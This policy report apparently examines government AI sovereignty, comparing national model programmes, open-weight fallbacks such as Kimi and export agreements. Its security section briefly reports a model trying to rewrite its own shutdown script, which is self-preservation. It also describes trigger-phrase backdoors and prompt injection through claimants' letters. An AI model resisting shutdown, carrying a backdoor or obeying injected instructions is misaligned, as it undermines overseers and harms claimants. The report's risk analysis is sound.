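The US government has repeatedly considered measures against Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). ifeng's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Axios, says the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' safety and accepted liability for incidents. Officials stopped these measures because they feared holding back innovation.

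Zhou writes that, as of October, Washington had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over copying. In November, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

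None of these measures would apply directly to a foreign benefits office. The liability rule would matter if the office ran Kimi in an American company's cloud, because the company might stop hosting it to avoid the risk. A copy on the office's own machines would keep working unless Washington persuaded the office's government to give it up. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

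China also wants foreign customers for its AI. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes Xi Jinping's promise in July of AI cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation. A ministry that chooses Kimi because it is cheap may find that both Washington and Beijing treat the choice as taking sides.

### Security objections to Chinese models

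The worry that a Chinese company could pass data to its government is a strong objection to using its API. It doesn't apply to running downloaded weights on machines with no outside connection, because the developer never receives the data.

A hidden backdoor is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then to recommend approving a claim, for example. Nobody can find this by reading the model's 2.8 trillion weights, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they include the phrase. The office can limit the damage by giving the model no power to act and having a caseworker sign every decision. Closed American models could also contain backdoors, and a foreign buyer has even less chance to inspect them.

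A claimant's letter could also contain malicious instructions to the model. In September 2025, CAISI reported that software agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. DeepSeek has released several models since, so the office would need to test the current one with letters that contain malicious instructions.

A downloaded model also lacks the filters that its developer runs around it. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them. A letter-drafting system has no access to such scripts, but an office that later lets the model operate its computers would have to build its own controls.

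The broadest objection to open-weight models is that criminals can use them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no developer can enforce safeguards after publication. Governments therefore have reason to care about what developers publish, but a benefits office has little reason to refuse a model that criminals already have.

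### When the fallback gives leverage

An open-weight system that the office hasn't built lowers the price only if it meets the condition for an outside option. Let Q be the value of the service on the open-weight model, r its yearly running cost, m the yearly cost of migrating and h the value of drafting by hand. With V and c as before, and no rival supplier, the condition is

Q − r − m > ½(V − c + h).

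The running example falls just short, with 63 on the left and 65 on the right. The office can change that without building the whole system by downloading the weights, testing them every year and getting the approvals in advance. If this cut the migration cost from 10 to 5, leaving would be worth 68, and the supplier would have to lower its price from 35 to 32. A better open-weight model would also force a price cut once Q passed 87.

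A supplier will also consider whether the government would actually switch models. If ministers have barred Chinese models, Kimi's score is irrelevant to the negotiation, and the strength of the office's threat depends on how capable Ergo or another permitted model is.

If a rival closed model already lets the office keep 75, an unbuilt open-weight system worth 68 adds nothing to the office's bargaining power over price. The open-weight system becomes valuable when one order cuts off all the American suppliers at once, but not immediately. An office that still needed 14 weeks of testing and approval would have to write about 2.5 million letters by hand in the meantime, while looking for chips at the same time as every other office in its position.

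Only a system already running on its own machines can protect the office from a sudden cut-off. The office could send that system one letter in ten every day, so that caseworkers learn what mistakes it makes and engineers know that it works. Handling the other nine wouldn't take many more machines, because the three servers that hold Kimi's weights have spare capacity when the drafts are short.

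## Programme records: what national models have cost and delivered

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo for free, yet dozens of governments are paying to train or adapt national models for use in their own countries. Few have published full accounts, but enough budgets, test scores and reports of actual use are available to compare some of these programmes with the alternatives.

### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

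The CNAS Sovereign AI Index listed 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions when it launched in April 2026, including 50 language models. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight model, and four did both, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by index co-author Pablo Chavez in the newsletter Consensus Drift.

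By June the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union. It listed about 63 model projects, of which 21, or a third, were from-scratch models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts the share at about 40 percent, presumably because it leaves out projects whose method is unknown.

The share of infrastructure and model projects that name a foreign partner fell from 69 percent in April to 63 percent in the August update. The fall may overstate the move towards independence, because the index counts a chipmaker as a partner only if the project discloses whose chips it uses. Some projects have not, including the University of Cape Town's $4.2 million computing centre.

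CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if the government has committed to it in a document, such as a contract or budget law, stated a national purpose, and contributed money or a resource such as computing time. The minimum contribution is $250,000 for model and data projects and $2 million for infrastructure. When a government doesn't publish a budget, the researchers judge the project by its scale. They exclude the United States and China, and any project older than December 2022.

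The index also leaves out contracts that mainly buy commercial AI access, even if the supplier fine-tunes the model for the customer. GOV.UK Chat's use of Claude would therefore not count, and the index can't show whether countries with national models buy less from abroad. Its model entries cover size, languages, training data and licence, but not test scores or numbers of users, and a project that has only been announced counts as much as one that serves millions of people.

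### What frontier training costs

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $490 million at a rental price of about $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold rate in its earlier research. If costs had risen at the newer rate since Grok 4, a similar run in December 2026 would cost nearly $3 billion. Grok 4 was unusually expensive for its time, so a typical run may cost less.

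Before the final training run, developers also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. They put the share at 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that publish many of their models. The full computing cost of developing a model is therefore perhaps four to ten times the cost of its final run.

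The table compares some of these sums with what governments have committed, converting rupees at 90 to the dollar.

| What the money pays for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion |
| Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud | $3.5 billion |
| IndiaAI Mission, all programmes over five years | $1.15 billion |
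| Z.ai's research computing, one year to mid-2025 | $216 million |
| BharatGen, an Indian university consortium | $110 million |
| Sarvam AI, an Indian company | $27 million |

Anthropic's figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and the three Indian figures come from Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*, Business Today (2026) and Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). India's five-year budget would pay for about eleven days of Anthropic's spending. Z.ai is a fairer comparison because it has stayed within months of the frontier on a much smaller budget than OpenAI's, but in one year it spent eight times as much on computing as India has committed to Sarvam.

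If the cost of a frontier training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, a fixed public budget that covers a tenth of a run today will in two years cover less than a hundredth.

Adapting an existing model is far cheaper than training a new one. Suppose a national laboratory used 64 chips for a month to train an open-weight model on the country's language and laws. That would take about 46,000 chip-hours and cost less than $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The engineers and the people who collect and check the training text would probably cost more than the chips.

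### Apertus, a Swiss research model

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, according to EPFL's *Apertus*.

Training the Swiss model Apertus took more than 10 million GPU hours on public computers, according to *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026). Renting that much time at $2 an hour would cost about $20 million. xAI's Grok 4, which came out two months before Apertus, used about 25 times as many hours. In July, when CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 of Apertus, which can also handle images and sound, the researcher Imanol Schlag said that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models".

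The canton of Ticino uses the smaller Apertus model to translate confidential government documents between Italian, German, French and several other languages. A local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the model for translation, and the canton runs it in its own data centre. Staff may also use the online translator DeepL, but they have to remove personal details from sensitive documents by hand.

EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that the small Apertus model scored 90 percent in Artificialy's tests before tuning and 94 percent afterwards. Meta's open-weight Llama Scout scored 91.4 percent, apparently without the same tuning. This suggests the small Swiss model is good enough for the canton's translation work, but a tuned Llama might have done as well. The canton planned to start with about 100 employees.

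The previous version of Artificialy's tool already used an open-weight model, Mistral's Mixtral, so Ticino didn't need Apertus to become independent of the large AI companies. The canton says it switched partly because the Apertus team publishes its training data and code, while Mistral publishes only the weights. Apertus gave Ticino a more transparent model, which a public administration may reasonably care about, but little extra protection against a cut-off.

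### Sarvam and India's identity service

India gives more weight to public services. Its government chose Sarvam, based in Bengaluru, as one of 12 organisations to build Indian models, and gave it money and computing time. The company trained its models inside India on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, with a core language-model team of about 15 people.

Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) tested Sarvam's two new models in April. The larger one, with about 105 billion weights, scored 18 on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which is about the same size, scored 33, and Mistral Small 4 scored 27. Sarvam had improved a great deal since its previous model, an adaptation of an earlier Mistral Small that scored 8, but it was still far behind models that anyone could download.

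Sarvam's own tests show a much smaller gap. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the larger model scores 81.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, compared with 80.8 percent for gpt-oss-120B. It beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then about nine months old, at competition mathematics but fixed only 45 percent of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 66.6 percent for Claude. Exam-style tests do not capture differences that appear in longer tasks. On a set of difficult command-line jobs, Artificial Analysis scored Sarvam's model at 1.5 percent and a Z.ai model of similar size at 20.5 percent.

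Artificial Analysis also found that the Sarvam models often gave wrong answers when they could have declined to answer. If a benefits office used these models, a claimant who got a confident wrong answer might miss a payment.

Sarvam's strongest argument is its models' performance in Indian languages. The company translated 110 questions into India's 22 officially recognised languages, and its larger model won about 90 percent of comparisons with other models. Sarvam used Google's Gemini 3 to judge the answers against reference answers written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so even this evidence for a national model depended on two closed American models. Sarvam's models also split Indian text into fewer tokens than other open models do, so a service that pays by the token would pay for fewer tokens to process the same text.

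The largest public use began before these models existed. In March 2025, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the Aadhaar identity system, hired Sarvam to build telephone agents that speak Indian languages. The agents help pensioners prove they are still alive, verify the age of people over 70 and warn residents about suspicious use of their identity. Sarvam AI's *Aadhaar activates voice agents for 4 crore Indians* reports that the agents have served 40 million people but doesn't identify the models that handle the calls. The project is therefore good evidence for Indian-language voice services but not for the models Sarvam released in 2026.

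The whole system runs on the authority's own machines with no outside connection, which protects it from a remote cut-off. But India still depends on American technology, because Sarvam trained its 2026 models using Nvidia's chips and software.

Sarvam's prices are low too. In November it released an improved version of its larger model, which costs 25 rupees, or about 28 cents, per million output tokens. Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, reports that the model's test results were comparable to those of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap closed model. At Sarvam's price, the short drafts in the benefits office example would cost about $1,300 a year in output tokens, compared with about $46,000 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Token costs hardly matter at prices this low, so the office should choose on quality.

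That same month, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could make India a digital colony (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Two days later, Bordoloi reported in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (2026) that Sarvam was also offering its customers Chinese models. The two can be consistent, since a customer can run an open-weight Chinese model inside India. But if India's flagship AI company also offers foreign models, its own probably can't yet do everything its customers want.

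### South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

South Korea's science ministry set up a competition among company-led consortia to build models from scratch. SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, is much larger than Apertus or Sarvam's models. It has 519 billion weights and uses 33 billion of them for each token. The company trained it for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, which CNAS says the company obtained itself. At $2 per chip-hour, the 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours would cost about $4 million to $5 million. The public contribution is undisclosed.

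A.X K1 shows how little a final training run can cost once a company has the chips and staff. The consortium also includes Rebellions, a Korean AI chip company, so the programme might eventually reduce Korea's dependence on Nvidia. The index doesn't cover how well the model performs or whether any ministry uses it.

The United Arab Emirates started earlier, when its Technology Innovation Institute released the 180-billion-weight Falcon-180B in September 2023 after training it on Amazon's cloud. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run cost about $10 million, a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4, which had come out six months before. Less than two years later, Grok 4 cost about 50 times as much to train as Falcon-180B.

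In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and the technology group G42 released K2-Think, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5. Adapting a strong foreign model had probably become a better use of their money than training a weaker one. The Emirates and Japan now account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment in the index, but much of that money goes into infrastructure. Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion government cloud keeps data inside the emirate, but it runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips that Oracle supplies as a cloud service, so an American order to Oracle could interrupt it, just as an order to Anthropic could interrupt Claude.

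### Mistral as a regional supplier

European governments can also use models from Mistral, a private French company. Chavez calls it the nearest thing to a frontier-class open-weight developer outside the United States and China. Six national projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, used its models. But after Poland announced its model in February 2025, no new national project in the index built on a Mistral model for the rest of that year. Spain and the EU were backing models trained from scratch instead.

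Mistral still wins government work. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to build AI systems for public administration. Lu and colleagues call the arrangement a hybrid of buying and building, because the systems run in European data centres under a board of European nationals. Morocco has also hired Mistral to develop models in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

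For a benefits office in Germany, buying from Mistral would mostly change which government could interrupt the service, and the French government is much less likely than the American one to cut off Germany. The price risk would be about the same unless the office chose one of Mistral's open-weight models, in which case it should also consider stronger open-weight models from other countries.

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It also encourages public bodies not to rely on a single vendor. The EU also plans to support "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train very large models. More European capacity would help Mistral and the publicly funded projects, but American companies would still design most of the chips. Using several vendors could help a benefits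 office much sooner, as long as the office tests switching between them. Christoph points out that contracts with several vendors keep open the option of leaving one, at a fraction of the cost of building models at home.

### Deciding whether to build

Lu and colleagues arrange a government's options by cost and control. The cheapest is API access, followed by a private instance of a closed model. A government can also license a company's model and fine-tune it, or connect a purchased model to its own records. Adapting an open-weight model gives more control, and training from scratch gives the most. Lu and colleagues recommend a mixture, for example buying first while investing in people and computers for later. Some of them worked on Apertus or on SEA-LION, Singapore's model for Southeast Asian languages, so they know the practical difficulties but may also favour building.

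Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) similarly treats sovereignty as a range of strategies. Christoph thinks the word "sovereignty" can justify almost any purchase and proposes a test that a finance ministry could apply. Under this test, a government should build something at home only if the bargaining power this brings towards a stated national goal is worth more than the best alternative use of the money. Otherwise it should share the cost with its neighbours or buy on terms that let it leave.

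The running example shows how demanding that test is. An open-weight system that was already in operation cut the benefits office's price from $35 million a year to $18.5 million. Suppose a national model would cost the same $12 million a year to run but provide a service worth only $70 million instead of $85 million. During a dispute, the office could fall back on a service worth $58 million a year after running costs, and the price would be $26 million. That would still save the office $9 million a year, enough to pay for the computing used to train a model like Apertus in a little over two years. But the free open-weight model saves $16.5 million a year without any training cost.

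The result changes if the foreign model writes the national language badly. If a national model provided a service worth 90 and the best open-weight model provided one worth only 70, the national model would lower the price to $16 million. A government can find out which case applies by having caseworkers grade letters from both models, which is much cheaper than training a model first.

### Waste, skills and insurance

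Critics of national models have a strong case on price. Christoph argues that a model many others also have adds no bargaining power, and 43 of the 50 language-model projects in the first index had published their weights or planned to. He contrasts Apertus with Japan's photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chip factories need. Few companies make them, so Japan could put pressure on South Korea in 2019 by restricting exports, although Korean companies then found other suppliers. Switzerland has already given Apertus away, so it can't put pressure on anyone by withholding it. Christoph would therefore pay for Apertus from the research budget. He also points out that Nvidia's chief executive tells governments to own their AI, and that Nvidia sells most of the chips they would need.

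Supporters reply that a training programme produces skilled people as well as a model. Sarvam's engineers built their own data, training and testing systems, and could use that experience to train a larger model or to adapt and check a foreign one. This benefit is real but hard to value, because skilled people can move to a foreign company. A country could also train many of the same people by paying them to adapt and run open-weight models.

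The insurance argument grew stronger after the June export order. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that governments abroad mainly saw the order as an American "kill switch" over models. Downloaded weights already insure against that, provided the country has the computers to run them. Training a national model insures against the slower risk that foreign developers stop publishing good models. This risk is serious for national programmes because they rely on a few publishers. Meta's Llama was the most common base in the index, but Meta has said its newer Muse Spark is not suitable for open release in its current form. Alibaba has also kept its latest flagship closed.

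How much a country should pay for that insurance depends on how quickly it could start training a model if needed. A laboratory that trains a modest model every year or two keeps its staff and data ready, and could share the cost of a larger model with other countries. Its models don't need to compete with Claude today. Christoph accepts such spending if it is small, staged and has a date for renewal or closure. A single model that a ministry announces and then stops funding gives almost no insurance, and 40 percent of the countries in the index have only one project.

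### Whether suppliers have responded

No published account of these programmes describes a foreign supplier lowering its price or improving its terms because a country had its own model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because government contracts are often confidential and suppliers don't have to explain their discounts. Prices for a given level of capability have also been falling by about 71 percent a year, so a cheaper renewal wouldn't show that a national model had helped.

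A government could look for an effect on foreign suppliers' offers by comparing those it received before and after its own model entered service, and by asking similar countries without a national model what they pay. Most programmes are too young for this, or their models don't do work that a foreign supplier would otherwise be paid for. Aadhaar's telephone agents may be the best candidate, since they already serve millions of people and the authority could show a foreign bidder that it doesn't need a foreign supplier.

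National programmes may have more influence on Washington than on suppliers' prices. CNAS argues that doubts about access are driving countries to build their own AI, and it urges the US government to make access to American AI more predictable. If officials take that advice, the programmes will have helped improve the terms of access, even though none of their models can replace Claude.

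## Access agreements: what buyer governments have obtained

Besides training a national model, a government can improve its terms by negotiating with the supplier or the supplier's government. The resulting agreements are the most direct evidence of leverage, because they record what each side was willing to give. Buyer governments have obtained chips, early access to some models and help with data centres. None has yet published a binding promise it received about price, notice, continued access or the right to leave.

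### Chips for the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has probably obtained more than any other buyer, mostly in hardware. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments signed an agreement for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. Six months later, in November, Washington let the Abu Dhabi group G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same allowance, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In July 2026, the United States moved the UAE into group A:5 of its export regulations, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Buyers in that group of close partners can receive some controlled goods without individual licences.

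The UAE paid for access mainly with investment. The White House said in May 2025 that the Emirates would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. The UAE embassy puts Emirati spending across the two countries at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Qatar followed on November 23, 2026, when the U.S. Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the department's new name for AI.) A third of the chips are for Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will run. The department links the deal to a 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, but that is more than five times Qatar's annual output, so much of it must be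 aspirational.

Both countries accepted American security conditions. Qatar's buyers must control physical and remote access to the chips and check who their customers are, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the equivalent requirements for G42 and Humain vague and asks Commerce to publish them. Until Commerce does, outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach or when Washington could stop approving shipments.

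Chips give the Gulf states some protection that a contract for Claude would not. Each installation of the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 24 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, so G42's allowance could run more than a thousand installations. If Washington switched off American models again, Abu Dhabi could keep public services going on machines it already had, provided the unpublished conditions allow it to use Chinese models. But Qatar's chips will arrive over two years, so it has to stay on good terms with Washington to receive them all.

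The American companies will be exposed too. Once they have installed up to 200,000 chips in Qatari buildings, they will have sunk a great deal of money where Qatar controls the land, the electricity and the law.

### Memoranda with AI companies

Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). Anthropic agreed to explore how Claude could improve public services. OpenAI agreed to consider investing in British data centres and to share technical information with the UK's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. The memoranda are not legally binding, so they don't oblige the companies to keep serving Britain or to keep their prices steady.

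Britain offered the companies little in return beyond goodwill and a chance to sell more later, so it could hardly expect enforceable promises.

OpenAI has made similar arrangements elsewhere through OpenAI for Countries, a programme it launched in May 2025. Estonia arranged ChatGPT accounts for secondary schools. In Germany, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a service for public employees that would run in German data centres on Microsoft's technology. These deals get AI into use quickly but make it harder to switch providers.

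Agreements with the American government can be just as weak. In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the non-binding Technology Prosperity Deal, which covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Three months later, the press reported that Washington had paused it to push for changes to Britain's digital services tax and food standards. The deal covered cooperation, not access to any model, but linking it to unrelated demands resembles the joint threats in Clayton and colleagues' theory.

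### The American export menu

Washington also has a standing offer for foreign buyers, the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies assemble packages that cover everything from chips to finished applications, and American diplomats present the approved packages abroad. Companies submitted 78 applications to the program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16, 2026, Commerce named the first 33 groups it had approved, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

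Most of the stated benefits of the American AI Exports Program go to sellers: faster export-licence reviews, diplomatic support and referrals for federal finance. Approval does not guarantee a licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). None of the eight items the call requires in every proposal concerns the buyer's price, notice, continuity of service or exit. Commerce knew that customers cared about these terms. Chavez reports that several companies had already raised the risk that the US government might disrupt or withdraw access.

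The rules also restrict which fallback models a package can include. Commerce will not approve a package that contains a Chinese open-weight model, whoever installs it. A European open-weight model can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the model for a package aimed at its own country, so Sarvam might in principle supply one for India. A benefits office that bought a package could therefore get Amazon's Ergo as its fallback but would have to install Kimi separately.

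On the day it named the 33 groups, Commerce also issued a rule requiring licences for AI chip sales to five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration's Pax Silica agreement* (2026) noted in January that Singapore was already a member of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, but the rule still applies to it.

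| Agreement | What the buyer obtained | What it gave | Published promise on price, notice, continuity or exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and the United States | Up to 35,000 chips for G42, trusted export status | Investment, security controls | None |
| Qatar and the United States | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Investment, security controls, monitoring | A commitment to authorise the chips; no published remedy |
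| UK memoranda with three developers | Cooperation, some priority access | Goodwill and a route to later sales | None; not legally binding |
| OpenAI's country partnerships | Tools for schools and offices, sometimes local hosting | Many new users | None |
| American AI exports programme | Packages with diplomatic and financial support | A choice limited to approved suppliers | None; no guarantee of a licence |

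### How allies fared in June 2026

After the June export order cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). An official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because the order was meant to protect American technology (Human Events, 2026, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access*). Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. The White House's official statement mentioned only an open line of communication with allies.

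At the G7 summit in Évian that Monday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed a softer arrangement under which "trusted partners", either countries or companies, would have regained access. The Financial Times broke the story, and three diplomats confirmed the talks to Reuters, whose report The Jerusalem Post published as *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. On Wednesday, the leaders promised closer cooperation on AI in a joint statement, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also proposed a US-led coalition to set AI rules. Canada was in favour, but the meeting produced nothing binding, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

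Lutnick's first exemptions, on June 26, covered no foreign customers, and no ally is publicly known to have regained access to Fable 5 before its general return on July 1. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June, while the order was still in force, but joining didn't bring it an exemption.

Axios reported that on July 1 the European Commission was still negotiating for Mythos 5 and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. During those 18 days, access to a second supplier helped the Commission more than any promise made in Évian.

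The episode is only moderate evidence that allies lack leverage. Officials believed they were containing a security flaw, and they had little reason to make exceptions while they were still arguing with Anthropic about a fix. The order also ended before allies could do much more than ask, and they might have used stronger measures if it had lasted longer.

### What buyers can offer or withhold

Foreign customers have changed American policy before. Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 led many of them to distrust American technology companies. Kerry (2026), then acting commerce secretary, recalls in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that he had to push the White House to consider the commercial damage. In January 2014, President Obama extended some privacy safeguards to foreigners. The EU's highest court later struck down two arrangements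 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, and each time Washington had to negotiate a replacement. After the second ruling, it created a special court for Europeans' complaints.

The EU had leverage there because its law could stop data flows that American companies needed. Even so, the improvements took years, and a US president can revoke the executive order behind the latest ones.

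The EU has since adopted a broader tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023. It lets the EU respond to economic pressure with tariffs, limits on trade in services or exclusion from public contracts. It applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The June order contained no demands on Europe, so it would probably not have qualified. The process is also slow, because the Commission can take up to four months to examine a case before member states vote. Excluding American AI from public contracts would also hurt the EU's own benefits offices unless they had a replacement ready.

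Energy gives some buyers leverage because data centres use so much of it. Chatham House thinks it may be the strongest source of leverage for middle powers (countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China). Commercial electricity in Saudi Arabia costs 30 to 50 percent less than the global average, according to Middle East Eye. But a country with plenty of energy still needs the technology to use it, and even the UAE depends on Nvidia and OpenAI for its flagship data centre. Stanford FSI cited Brazil's energy as an example of something Washington wants, but a few months later Brazil was on the list of countries that need chip licences.

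Makers of chip equipment have the most obvious power to retaliate. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the high-speed memory that AI processors need. American chip companies depend on both. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) calls this mutual dependence a reason for restraint and warns that using it as a threat would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

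An American cutoff would also take effect faster than a Dutch one. Washington can stop API calls within hours, while chip factories could keep using the ASML machines they already own for some time after a Dutch export ban, though perhaps not for long without ASML's engineers to service them. American export rules also cover some foreign-made equipment, so Washington could respond to a Dutch threat by threatening ASML.

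Stanford FSI adds that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because its targets will then look for other suppliers. The same applies to Washington's control over AI access.

### Bargaining as a group

Joint bargaining would let small countries offer a larger market and share the cost of alternatives. The African Union has the strongest need for it. Atlantic Council fellow Yasmine Abdillahi argues that African countries are in a weak position when they negotiate separately, since each has little domestic research capacity and almost no AI infrastructure to fall back on. She considers joint negotiation the most urgent option because local data centres take years to build and independent AI capacity may take a decade.

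She may be too hopeful about the speed. African Union members adopted their convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023. But a common negotiating position doesn't need a ratified treaty, and 54 states endorsed an African declaration on AI in April 2025.

Abdillahi cites as a precedent the 1990s dispute over encryption, in which the EU secured looser American controls for its members first. By then, however, foreign programmers had written hundreds of competing products, so European governments were asking Washington to give up a control that buyers could already get around. African governments would have a similar argument over tasks that open-weight models can do, but a much weaker one over frontier cybersecurity models.

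Holding a group together is difficult because the other side can buy off its members one at a time. Suppose five countries refuse to sign up for American AI packages until Washington guarantees notice before any cut-off. The guarantee would be worth 20 to each country, each loses 4 by holding out, and they have an even chance of success. Each expects a net gain of 6, so Washington can win one over with a private deal worth 7. If that country's departure cuts the others' chance of success to 30 percent, their expected gain falls to 2 each, and an offer of 3 is enough to win over the next.

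Britain asked for its own exemption, and the Gulf states negotiated their own chip allowances. Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica before the EU did, and France at first opposed the EU joining.

Washington may also object to rival groups. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the State Department would tell signatories of the Pax Silica declaration that they can't also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was a new AI organisation led by China, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Brookings also expects that Washington could threaten such a coalition with chip tariffs or conditions on chip licences.

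Brookings proposes that members commit to buying from one another in areas such as hospitals, power grids and railways. A country that left would lose customers as well as allies, which would give members more reason to refuse a private deal with Washington. The EU can already hold its members together to some extent, because the Commission negotiates trade for all 27 and no single country can veto use of the Anti-Coercion Instrument. But new EU borrowing to pay for joint computing would need unanimous support. The African Union has neither a common trade negotiator nor an anti-coercion instrument, so it would have to rely on its members to keep their commitments.

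### A customer with power over its supplier

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon is a buyer that can also make the rules for its supplier. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the talks collapsed. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Atlantic Council says the Pentagon had never before given an American company that label. DW reported in June that the resulting blacklist would take effect later in the year and could severely limit Anthropic's federal contracts.

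The Pentagon's power came from its legal authority, which could also affect what other government contractors buy. The size of its budget mattered little. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, less than the company spent on computing and infrastructure in two days during the third quarter of 2026. Few countries will be larger customers than that, so threatening to buy elsewhere will put little pressure on a leading supplier.

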